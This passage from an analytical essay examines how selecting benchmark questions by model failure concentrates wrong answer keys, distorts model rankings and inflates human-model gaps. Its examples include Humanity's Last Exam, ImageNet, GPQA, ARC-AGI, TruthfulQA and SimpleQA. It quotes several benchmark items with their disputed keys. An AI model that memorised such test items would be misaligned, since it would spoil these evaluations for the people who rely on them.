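In general, if w is the share of wrong keys in the pool and a is the adversary's accuracy on sound questions,

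share of wrong keys after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

This assumes that the adversary's answer never matches a wrong key. But a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or picks the wrongly keyed option by luck. If the adversary matched half of the wrong keys, only 15 of them would remain after filtering, and the last two shares would fall to 13% and 34%.

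Wrong keys also limit the score any model can reach. On the benchmark in the second row, a model that gave the true answer to every question would score 76%. If it were also certain of every answer, as it should be, it would look overconfident by 24 percentage points. On the benchmark in the third row, the same model would score 49% and look overconfident by 51 points. Asking the questions again or testing a model that had no part in the filtering would not fix this, because the keys would still be wrong.

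### Images that people labelled again

Measuring this effect requires a pool in which every key has been checked, including those of the discarded items. ImageNet comes close. Each of its photographs is labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) ran 66 image classifiers on those images and counted the wrong labels among the ones the classifiers failed.

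By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images that one standard classifier got wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers got wrong. The older relabelling gives higher figures, 15.7% for all images and 69% for those that every classifier got wrong. Only 11% of the images that all 66 got wrong were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a benchmark builder would hope to find.

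The typical classifier failed only about half of the wrongly labelled images, so the assumption that a wrong key always counts as a failure does not hold here. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet's own labels and probably learned some of the same mistakes. Even so, Guo's figures imply that about 21% of the wrongly labelled images were missed by all 66 classifiers, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

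Careful checking after the filter can apparently undo the concentration of wrong labels. ImageNet-A started with images that a classifier had misclassified, but people then selected those that showed one clear object. An annotator who saw no model outputs found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 images they could judge, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. They could not judge another 60, so the true share across all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

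Light checking seems to catch fewer wrong answer keys. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but Guo found that 32% of the benchmark's images from ImageNet had no correct label among their accepted answers.

### FutureHouse's audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong keys could easily have piled up in Humanity's Last Exam, because its questions had to stump several strong models. Phan and colleagues also told reviewers they did not have to fully verify a question's rationale if this would take more than five minutes.

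In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed apparent errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on it. The company then audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Human experts, helped by the company's research tools, compared the answers and rationales with published research. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes them more loosely as incorrect or misleading.

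One of the questions is how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the answer key gives one hour. But FutureHouse and an outside expert read the pharmacy standard to mean that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that ampules are for immediate use. A model that confidently answered "immediate use" would have been marked wrong, which would have added to its measured calibration error.

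Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objects that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that chemists expect it to be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it. This key depends on an odd reading of the question, which may be why models failed it, but it is not plainly wrong, as the first key seems to be.

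Phan and colleagues responded with their own expert reviews, from which they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the exam overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The second figure would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. Much of the difference between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts must object. They also point out that experts often disagree on other difficult benchmarks, especially about health.

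A separate check of physics questions gave a similar result. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a 2026 study of how well models can monitor each other's reasoning, needed problems with several reasoning steps and an exact answer. It reports that 16 of the 99 questions examined closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

Filtering could have produced these rates even if the question writers were careful. About 13,000 of the 70,000 logged attempts, or 18.6%, defeated the models. If these included every attempt with a wrong key, an error rate of 2.9% across all attempts would produce a rate of 15.4% among the 13,000, and 5.4% would produce 29%. This calculation treats each attempt as a separate question and assumes that the reviewers neither removed nor added errors. Confirming the explanation would require checking the keys of the discarded attempts.

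### HLE-Verified

A team from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, went through all 2,500 public questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, describe two stages:

1. *Check.* Outside experts judged the problem, the answer and the rationale separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then accepted a question only if they found nothing wrong with its problem or answer.
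2. *Repair.* For questions that seemed fixable, two independent expert teams proposed corrections that kept the purpose of the question. Models proposed further repairs. Internal experts chose or combined the proposals and checked the result.

The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because it could not establish whether they were valid. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but they were not necessarily all wrong. Some revisions only improved a rationale, which has no effect on scores, and many uncertain questions were in fields where the team found answers hard to verify.

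One of the wrong keys was for a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The answer in the key was "less than always", because of small numerical differences between hardware operations. In theory the second model always accepts the draft, so a model that answered "always" was wrongly marked as incorrect.

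Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only questions whose problem or answer had changed:

| Model | Accuracy, all | Calibration error, all | Accuracy, corrected questions | Calibration error, corrected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56% → 49% | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74% → 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40% → 32% | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59% → 27% |
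| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45% → 36% | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55% → 46% | 14.2% → 48.2% | 70% → 39% |
| Qwen3 Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66% → 57% | 14.2% → 48.5% | 79% → 44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56% → 46% | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70% → 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73% → 63% | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83% → 47% |

For most of the models, the accuracy gain on the full set is about 26% of the gain on the corrected questions, so corrected questions must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Calibration error on the full set fell by 7 to 10 points, roughly as much as accuracy rose. The models' average confidence hardly changed, so calibration error fell almost entirely because more answers were marked correct.

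Errors in the questions and keys thus account for between an eighth and a fifth of these models' original calibration error. The remaining error is still large, from 32% to 63%, although the uncertain questions may contain more wrong keys.

Judging by the figures, every model also did better on the corrected questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the corrected questions and about 40% on the others, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% and about 24%. We would expect this if many of the corrected questions had got through the filter because of their errors and were never especially hard. But the gap could also arise because the rest of the exam still contains the uncertain questions, or because models helped propose the repairs, which may have moved some keys towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues say that experts made the final decisions and that they did not treat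 agreement between models as proof, but experts who see a model's proposal may still find it persuasive.

### What happens when auditors look only at failures

Most of the wrong keys will be among the questions that models fail, but a model can also match a wrong key and receive credit for a wrong answer. An audit of only the failed questions misses these cases, so it can raise a score but not lower it.

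On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo added the correct labels to the accepted answers but kept the wrong ones. Guo then accepted only labels for objects that people had found in each image, and excluded images that contained none of the 1,000 classes. On the remaining images, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% were now marked right, but 13% of those previously marked right were now marked wrong because the model had named objects that were not in the image. Almost all of the apparent 8-point gain depended on still counting those answers as correct.

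OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, in which automated tests serve as the answer key. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one flawed task, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected many correct programs.

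The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the overall rate would be 16%. Epoch AI had estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were invalid, so the two organisations must also have disagreed about what counts as a flaw. Epoch AI adds that a program can pass the tests and still introduce new bugs, which would make scores too high. An audit restricted to failures cannot detect this.

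Disagreement between models and a key is also weak evidence that the key is wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks that flagged a question if at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. An automated verifier then checked 998 of the flagged questions against sources. The key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. In the rest, the verifier was uncertain or found both answers wrong. Replacing the keys with the models' shared answers would have introduced far more errors than it removed.

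A better audit includes questions that the models appeared to get right. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) does this for a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Human reviewers received all 73 questions that an earlier check had flagged as probably defective, along with two random samples of 40 questions each. One sample came from questions where the tests had rejected some answers but the check had found no defect in the key, and the other came from the 305 questions where the tests had never rejected an answer. The reviewers did not see the models' answers or know which group a question belonged to. Auditors can use such samples to estimate the error rate among successes as well as failures, and weight each group by its size.

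### Ambiguous questions

A question can also lack a single right answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists examples such as duplicate options, answers that depend on a convention, and pairs of responses that are almost equally good. Such questions pass through a failure filter easily, because a model can give a defensible answer that doesn't match the key.

Guo measured this on VQA v2, a set of questions about images with ten human answers each. Fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer on 19% of the sampled questions, compared with 66% of the questions that all six tested models failed. Filtering with AFLite also tends to keep examples on which annotators disagree. However, AdVQA's builders kept questions that had fooled a model and then removed those that annotators judged invalid. Guo found such disagreement on only 10.5% of AdVQA questions.

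When a question is clear but its key is wrong, a model that knows the answer has no reason to doubt it. Ambiguity, however, is visible in the wording, so a well-calibrated model should be less sure that its answer will match the key. Models do this to some extent. When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty problem statements, the models' average confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 points. High confidence on an ambiguous question can therefore be a fault, and a builder who deletes all such questions can no longer test for it.

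## Whose scores fall most when questions are selected by failure?

A filtered benchmark could make comparisons unfair even if its answer key were perfect. If questions are kept because one model failed them, that model will tend to score worst on them. The same applies to a family of related models, and to people.

Take two models, A and B, that each answer 75% of 1,000 questions correctly, and suppose that 150 questions defeat both of them. A fails 250 questions in all. B fails 150 of those and answers the other 100 correctly, so it scores 40% on a benchmark made from A's failures. A scores 0% if its answers never change. In general,

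B's score on A's failures = 1 − (share of the pool that both fail) / (share that A fails)

which is 1 − 0.15 / 0.25 here. B therefore suffers to the extent that its errors resemble A's. A third model, C, is slightly worse than both, but its errors have nothing to do with theirs:

| Model | Whole pool | A's failures | B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0% | 40% |
| B | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% |

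The weakest model scores highest on both filtered benchmarks, and whether A or B ranks higher depends only on which one the builder used as the adversary.

If A's answers vary from run to run, A will recover some of its score on a second attempt. By the rule for retests, it recovers 75% times the share of its variance that comes from run-to-run variation. A would overtake B only if that share exceeded 53%.

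### Eighteen models as adversaries

Phang and colleagues ran an early systematic test of this, using 18 language models of the BERT generation and four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning. Each model served in turn as the adversary for AFLite, which discards questions that simple classifiers can answer from the adversary's embeddings. Phang and colleagues then evaluated all 18 models on every filtered test.

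They trained the copies that took the tests separately from the copies that did the filtering, so an adversary is never just repeating its own recorded mistakes. The two copies share only a pretrained model, the network before it was trained for the task.

On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, while guessing would give about 33%. Scores fell less on the two multiple-choice tests, where most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversaries. Phang and colleagues suggest that the models had mastered these tests less fully, so filtering removed fewer easy questions.

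The models' ranking changed with the adversary. Stronger models still tended to score higher on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but strong adversaries badly distorted the ranking on the two inference tests.

Phang and colleagues suggest that random variation explains part of this. A strong adversary leaves mostly questions that no model can answer reliably, so all the models score close to random guessing and small random differences determine their ranking. After the strongest filters, the scores on MNLI and SNLI all lay between about 35% and 45%. With eighteen models spread over 10 points, the average gap between adjacent models is about 0.6 points. If 1,000 questions remained, random variation would typically shift each score by about 1.5 points, enough to move a model past several others.

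Noise does not explain why the adversaries dropped in the ranking, though. When the filter used a model's own pretrained base, that model fell several places, unless it was one of the weakest and already at the bottom. None rose, whereas random reshuffling would have moved some of the weaker models up.

People also disagreed more about the surviving questions. Five crowd workers had labelled each MNLI question, and at least three had to agree for it to be accepted. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full test, 73.2% on the questions that survived the strongest adversary, and 90.6% on those that this adversary's filter removed in its first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the contested questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the reason, a comparison between two models on the filtered test depends heavily on labels that a sizeable minority of people would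 dispute.

They found signs of the same penalty in questions that people had written against a live model. RoBERTa was the adversary in the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, and a fresh copy trained only on ordinary data scored clearly below chance on both. Most other models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. This evidence is more limited because only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for such a dataset.

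### A grammar test with five adversaries

The penalty also appears in current models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 30 languages. Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences, and an app immediately showed them which of five models had misjudged each one. A sentence qualified if at least two models misjudged it. Three models misjudged a Finnish sentence meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand", which used *Thaimaaseen* instead of the correct *Thaimaahan*.

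The panel consisted of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. Burkert and colleagues left out the developers' flagship models to keep the test from reflecting the particular weaknesses of the models at the top of the leaderboard. The linguists then checked each other's sentences without knowing which models had failed, and about 83% of the sentences passed. For each language, the team kept 50 correct and 50 faulty sentences, giving priority to those that the most panel models had misjudged.

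The score is the Matthews correlation, which is +1 for perfect judgement, 0 for guessing and −1 if every judgement is wrong. When a model makes as many mistakes on correct sentences as on faulty ones, the score equals twice its accuracy minus 1. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, both scored 0.36, which corresponds to 68% accuracy.

Three of the panel models scored far below zero: DeepSeek V3.1 (−0.19), GPT-4o (−0.24) and Llama 4 Maverick (−0.31). But the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.23, among the best results. It was the strongest of the five in the team's own multilingual tests, and each linguist had to supply only five sentences that tricked it, so its failures had less influence on the benchmark.

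Qwen3 235B had the lowest score, −0.34, although neither it nor any other model from its developer was on the panel. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that many models share, and requiring at least two failures favours sentences that exploit them. Qwen3 235B is an extreme case of model B in the example above. A model outside the panel can do as badly as the panel's own models if its errors closely match theirs.

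To find out whether relatives of the panel models also suffer, the team ran the following test:

1. Pick a family, such as Meta's models.
2. Keep only the sentences that tricked at least two of the *other* four panel models. These would have qualified without Meta's help.
3. Score every model again on the reduced set, and subtract the average change for all other families from the average change for Meta's.

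| Family | Sentences left, out of 3,000 | Gain relative to other families |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2,196 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek | 2,198 | 0.07 |
| xAI | 2,299 | 0.07 |
| Google | 2,405 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2,298 | −0.01 |

The xAI figure is the most informative because Grok 4.1 Fast is not on the leaderboard, so the whole gain comes from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which had no part in choosing the sentences. DeepSeek's models still gained 0.06 when the team left out DeepSeek's panel member. For Google and OpenAI, the shifts are smaller than the sampling error in a single model's score, so the panel's composition hardly affects the comparison between their models at the top.

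The figure for Meta is harder to interpret. Burkert and colleagues describe the reduced sets as easier than the full one, but this can hardly be true for the other families. Exactly two panel models, Meta's and one other, got each removed sentence wrong, and sentences that only two models got wrong were the easiest in the benchmark. Removing them should lower the other families' scores, which adds to Meta's *relative* gain. Besides Llama 4 Maverick, the only Meta model in the results is Llama 3.3 70B. It scored exactly zero in 17 of the 20 less well-resourced languages, as a model that always gives the same answer would, and such a score stays the same whichever sentences remain. Its relative gain of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence that Meta's models inherit each other's mistakes.

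In another respect, the test probably understates the penalty, because the reduced set still includes sentences that tricked Llama 4 Maverick and two or more other models. The team had prioritized such sentences.

Selection also affects how far apart the models appear. Burkert and colleagues tested five model configurations on 541 sentences that had passed review but were not in the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 0.90. On the benchmark, the same two scored 0.36 and 0.18, so the gap between them was 0.18 instead of 0.04.

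The 541 sentences, however, were selected by success, since the team used only those that at most one of the five panel models had got wrong. This raises the models' scores and pushes them together near the top, so the gap on sentences from everyday text could be larger than 0.04.

### Gaps between people and models

People's answers can be part of the filter too. Suppose that a model and a group of people each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and that their errors are independent. Both are right on 810 questions, only the people are right on 90, only the model is right on 90, and both are wrong on 10. The builder can now produce almost any gap:

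| What the builder keeps | Questions | People | Model | People's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Questions that people got right | 900 | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| Questions that the model got wrong | 100 | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| Questions that people got right and the model got wrong | 90 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Questions that the model got right and people got wrong | 90 | 0% | 100% | −100 points |

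Most of the 100-point lead comes from selecting on the model's failures. Requiring that people succeed adds only 10 points, because they succeed on most questions. This requirement would add much more with questions that people found hard.

Benchmark builders often have a good reason to require that people can answer the questions. A question that people can answer probably has a correct answer key and enough information, so the requirement removes many of the defective questions that filtering for model failure would otherwise keep. But it also makes the human score depend on the selection. The builders of the three best-known benchmarks of this kind used people and models in different ways.

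### GPQA: specialists pass, other skilled people fail

GPQA contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. It reports that skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

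The Diamond subset consists of 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. The specialists' 31-point lead on the full set already reflects questions designed to defeat non-specialists with a search engine. The lead must be larger on Diamond, where the two checkers score 100% by construction.

Neither condition involves models, so a model's score on Diamond falls only to the extent that its errors resemble those of the non-specialists. There is a little evidence that they do. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* fitted a statistical model to 165 Diamond questions and flagged six. Weaker models answered these almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong option, as the question writers had wanted non-specialists to do.

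GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. By September 2026, the best score on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard was 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because the benchmark was saturated.

Whether such a model has overtaken specialists depends on which human score is used. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* page, which documents a public version of the test, gives a specialist baseline of 69.7% on Diamond. That can't be the score of the two checkers used to select the questions, since they got all of them right. If it comes from other specialists, the fall from 100% to 69.7% is regression to the mean, because the checkers' success depended partly on which specialist happened to receive which question. A score of 95% is below the checkers' score but far above that of fresh specialists, who are the fairer comparison.

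The conditions of the human test also matter, since people with half an hour and a search engine will do better than people with neither. Benchmark builders seldom report these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviews 101 reports on benchmarks for models that read images. Only 49 give a human baseline, and just one of those states a time limit.

### BIG-Bench Hard: models lose on every task

BIG-Bench Hard excludes every task on which a model had beaten the average human rater. This rule guaranteed that models would trail people on the benchmark when it was released, and that result doesn't show how the two compared on the excluded tasks.

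This selection is less severe than it sounds, for two reasons. Each task had to have at least 103 examples, so luck can move a score by several points but cannot create a large gap between people and models who are equally good. The builders also compared people with the *best* model on each task. With many models tested, one will sometimes beat the human average by luck on a task where people were only slightly ahead, and that task is then excluded.

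The average human rater is only a moderate standard for comparison, and the models' scores depended on how researchers asked the questions. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reports that GPT-3, PaLM and other large models of 2022 failed to beat the average rater when asked to answer *directly*, without intermediate steps. Asking this way may have caused some of the gap.

### ARC-AGI: puzzles that people can solve

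ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that need almost no prior knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The second version follows the guideline "easy for humans, hard for AI". In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report testing candidate puzzles on 407 people and keeping a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two attempts.

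This human filter accounts for only about 4 points of the 63-point gap between people and OpenAI's o3 model. People solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including those in puzzles the team later discarded, and 66% of those in the puzzles it kept. At the time, o3 scored 3%. When Chollet and colleagues say that people can solve 100% of the tasks, they mean that at least two people solved each one, which is compatible with the average person failing a third of the test grids.

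How strongly the puzzles were selected against models is harder to quantify. A designer who knows what current systems can do can select against them without running a filter. Chollet and colleagues designed the new puzzles to resist brute-force search by computer programs, though they did not drop puzzles for having been solved by a particular language model. Brute-force programs had supplied many of the correct answers in a 2020 contest, whose entries together solved 49% of the first version's private puzzles.

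The third version replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals players must discover without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that ten members of the public tried each game and that a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed all its levels. Games that fell short went back to their developers for changes. This standard is lenient, since a game that only one person in five can complete has a 62% chance of meeting it. Many games did much better, with six or more people completing them.

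The scoring tilts the comparison further towards people. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (baseline number of actions / model's number of actions)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. Later levels count for more, and a level that the model does not complete scores zero. The baseline is the middle result among the people who *completed* the level, so those who gave up do not affect it. Someone who finished every level with 1.5 times the baseline number of actions would score 44%, and someone who got stuck halfway would score less. The "100%" for people and the scores for models are thus different measures, and an average member of the public would not reach 100% on the models' scale.

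When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best models of four developers scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The gap is real, although the scoring rule exaggerates it. The test stops a model after about five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A model that completed only the opening level of each game, using all the allowed actions, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or 0.27%, because the opening level counts for one fifteenth of a five-level game. The March models can hardly have got beyond the opening levels, which the foundation designed to be easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds.

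### What the fast gains reveal about the first gap

The gap did not last. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Part of the rise may come from a change in the test setup. In March, the foundation ran models without a harness, the software that manages a model's input and memory. In September, the standard setup let the model carry forward notes it chose. The setup can change scores a great deal. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, 37 points more than with ARC Prize's. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100%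 for GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar adaptation.

The foundation had seen this before the launch. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while working on a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. So only part of the March gap reflected what the test allowed the models to do.

Models from four developers all failed almost completely at first, which points to a weakness they had in common. If the builders had merely collected one adversary's unlucky failures, other models would have done much better from the start. Developers can remove a real weakness between March and September by working on it, so the later scores don't show that the first gap was an illusion.

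The speed of the gains is evidence against the gap being a fundamental limit. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the month the benchmark launched, describes a preview in which the best system reached 12.58% while most human players succeeded. It concludes that even systems that reason well "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". Within six months, a model was completing most of the games. Either the models acquired those capabilities very quickly, or the games required less than the survey suggested.

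It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Developers could have trained models on many similar games, and the foundation suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier versions. While solving a puzzle from the second version, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colour code, although the prompt did not mention it. To make such preparation less useful, the foundation made the third version's private games quite different from its public ones. This protects better against memorised solutions than against general practice at unfamiliar games. It is debatable whether such practice should count as preparation for the test or as the ability the test measures.

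In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, calls the September result impressive but expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He also quotes ARC Prize's statement that the model surpasses human performance on 96% of the levels. Both can be true, because neither the lead on these games nor the deficit in March measures how models compare with people in general.

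Progress will also usually look faster on benchmarks that builders chose for their difficulty than on tasks that models could already do. The kinds of task on which models are furthest behind leave the most room for improvement, and developers have the strongest incentive to work on them. Faisal reports that the winning score in the annual contest on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, a gain of 67 points, whereas a model that already scores 80% on a test can gain at most 20.

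## How do the same models do on unfiltered questions and ordinary requests?

Giving the same model both filtered and unfiltered questions is the most direct way to measure how much a filter lowers its score. Few published comparisons do this without also changing the kind of question, the scoring or the model's access to the web. Models usually make far fewer errors on ordinary requests than on questions chosen for difficulty, but even the top-scoring models on benchmarks fall short on some everyday office work.

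### TruthfulQA's two halves

One early benchmark contains both kinds of question. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it replied that you may develop arthritis. They wrote the 817 questions in two steps:

1. *With a filter.* They tried each question several times on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions.
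2. *Without a filter.* They used what they had learned to write 380 more questions that they expected some people and models to get wrong, but did not test these on GPT-3.

Each answer received a truth score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that it was true. "No comment" counted as true. Lin and colleagues give average scores for all 817 questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones, so the score on the filtered questions follows from the counts:

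filtered score = (817 × score on all − 380 × score on unfiltered) / 437

For the largest GPT-3, this is (817 × 0.209 − 380 × 0.284) / 437, or 0.14.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (the adversary) | 14% | 28% | 14 points |
| The same model, with a prompt that encourages truthful answers | 58% | 60% | 2 points |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 22% | 26% | 4 points |
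| GPT-3, 350 million | 29% | 38% | 9 points |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 24% | 29% | 5 points |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29% | 30% | 1 point |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 40% | 38% | −2 points |

The adversary scored only half as well on the questions it had helped to select, and no other model's score dropped as much. With about 400 questions in each half, chance can easily shift these differences by 3 points, so most of the smaller ones are weak evidence of a real effect.

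The second row is the most surprising because it describes the same network. Changing GPT-3's prompt removed almost all of the filter's effect. Many of the new answers avoided the question, and raters found only 63% of them informative, compared with 98% under the default prompt. In this case, the penalty for being the adversary applied much more to GPT-3 with a particular prompt than to GPT-3 in general.

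The filter may also have contributed to the benchmark's best-known result, that larger models were less truthful. Between the two largest sizes of GPT-3, the score fell from 24% to 21% on all the questions but rose from 26% to 28% on the unfiltered ones. The last step of the decline may therefore come from the filter, although these changes are small enough to be chance. The rest of the decline does not depend on the filter, since the smallest GPT-3 scored 38% on the unfiltered questions, 10 points more than the largest. Scores on those questions also fell with size for the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, from 38% to 29%, and these models were not used in the filtering.

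Even the unfiltered half doesn't represent ordinary questions, because Lin and colleagues wrote it to expose misconceptions. When they turned questions into plain trivia by changing one to three words in each, the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models were highly truthful, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues warn that the benchmark may over- or underestimate how truthful a model is in actual use.

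These scores are now out of date. Lin and colleagues expected further training to help more than size alone, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports this. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before it was trained on human feedback, and much better afterward.

### How SimpleQA's questions were chosen

OpenAI has since tested several models on a filtered benchmark, SimpleQA, and on prompts like those people send to ChatGPT. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA as 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. One question asks for the exact date Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified gold.

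The question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one of the four models with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let some easier questions through. A second person then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in only if the two people's answers matched.

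This filter is lenient. If each of the four models had an independent 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would still pass 59% of the time because at least one model would fail. But the writers knew they needed hard questions, so they had a reason to look for obscure facts from the start. GPT-4o answered 38% of the finished questions correctly.

Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's models to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly, which they take as a sign that the questions are hard for leading models in general. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%, which makes the comparison less clear. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38%. Claude's lead could come from the filter, or from Claude attempting only questions that were easier for it.

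They also measured calibration in two ways. When they asked models to state their confidence, every model was consistently overconfident. When they asked each question 100 times and took the share of attempts giving the most common answer as the model's confidence, o1-preview's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Both measures used the same benchmark, so the choice of questions cannot explain the difference. The filter probably lowered o1-preview's accuracy. If so, the second measure would have shown it to be underconfident on the unfiltered candidate questions.

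Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's answer keys are wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found incorrect labels, near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics, and produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. The comparison below uses the original version.

### GPT-5 on SimpleQA and in ChatGPT

A system card is a document in which a developer reports tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two main models, the fast gpt-5-main and the slower gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers. Their predecessors were GPT-4o and o3 respectively. OpenAI tested all four on SimpleQA without web access, and on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations with web access. The last two columns come from OpenAI's chart of the ChatGPT results:

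| Model | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | ChatGPT prompts: false claims | ChatGPT prompts: responses with a major false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 12.9% | 20.6% |

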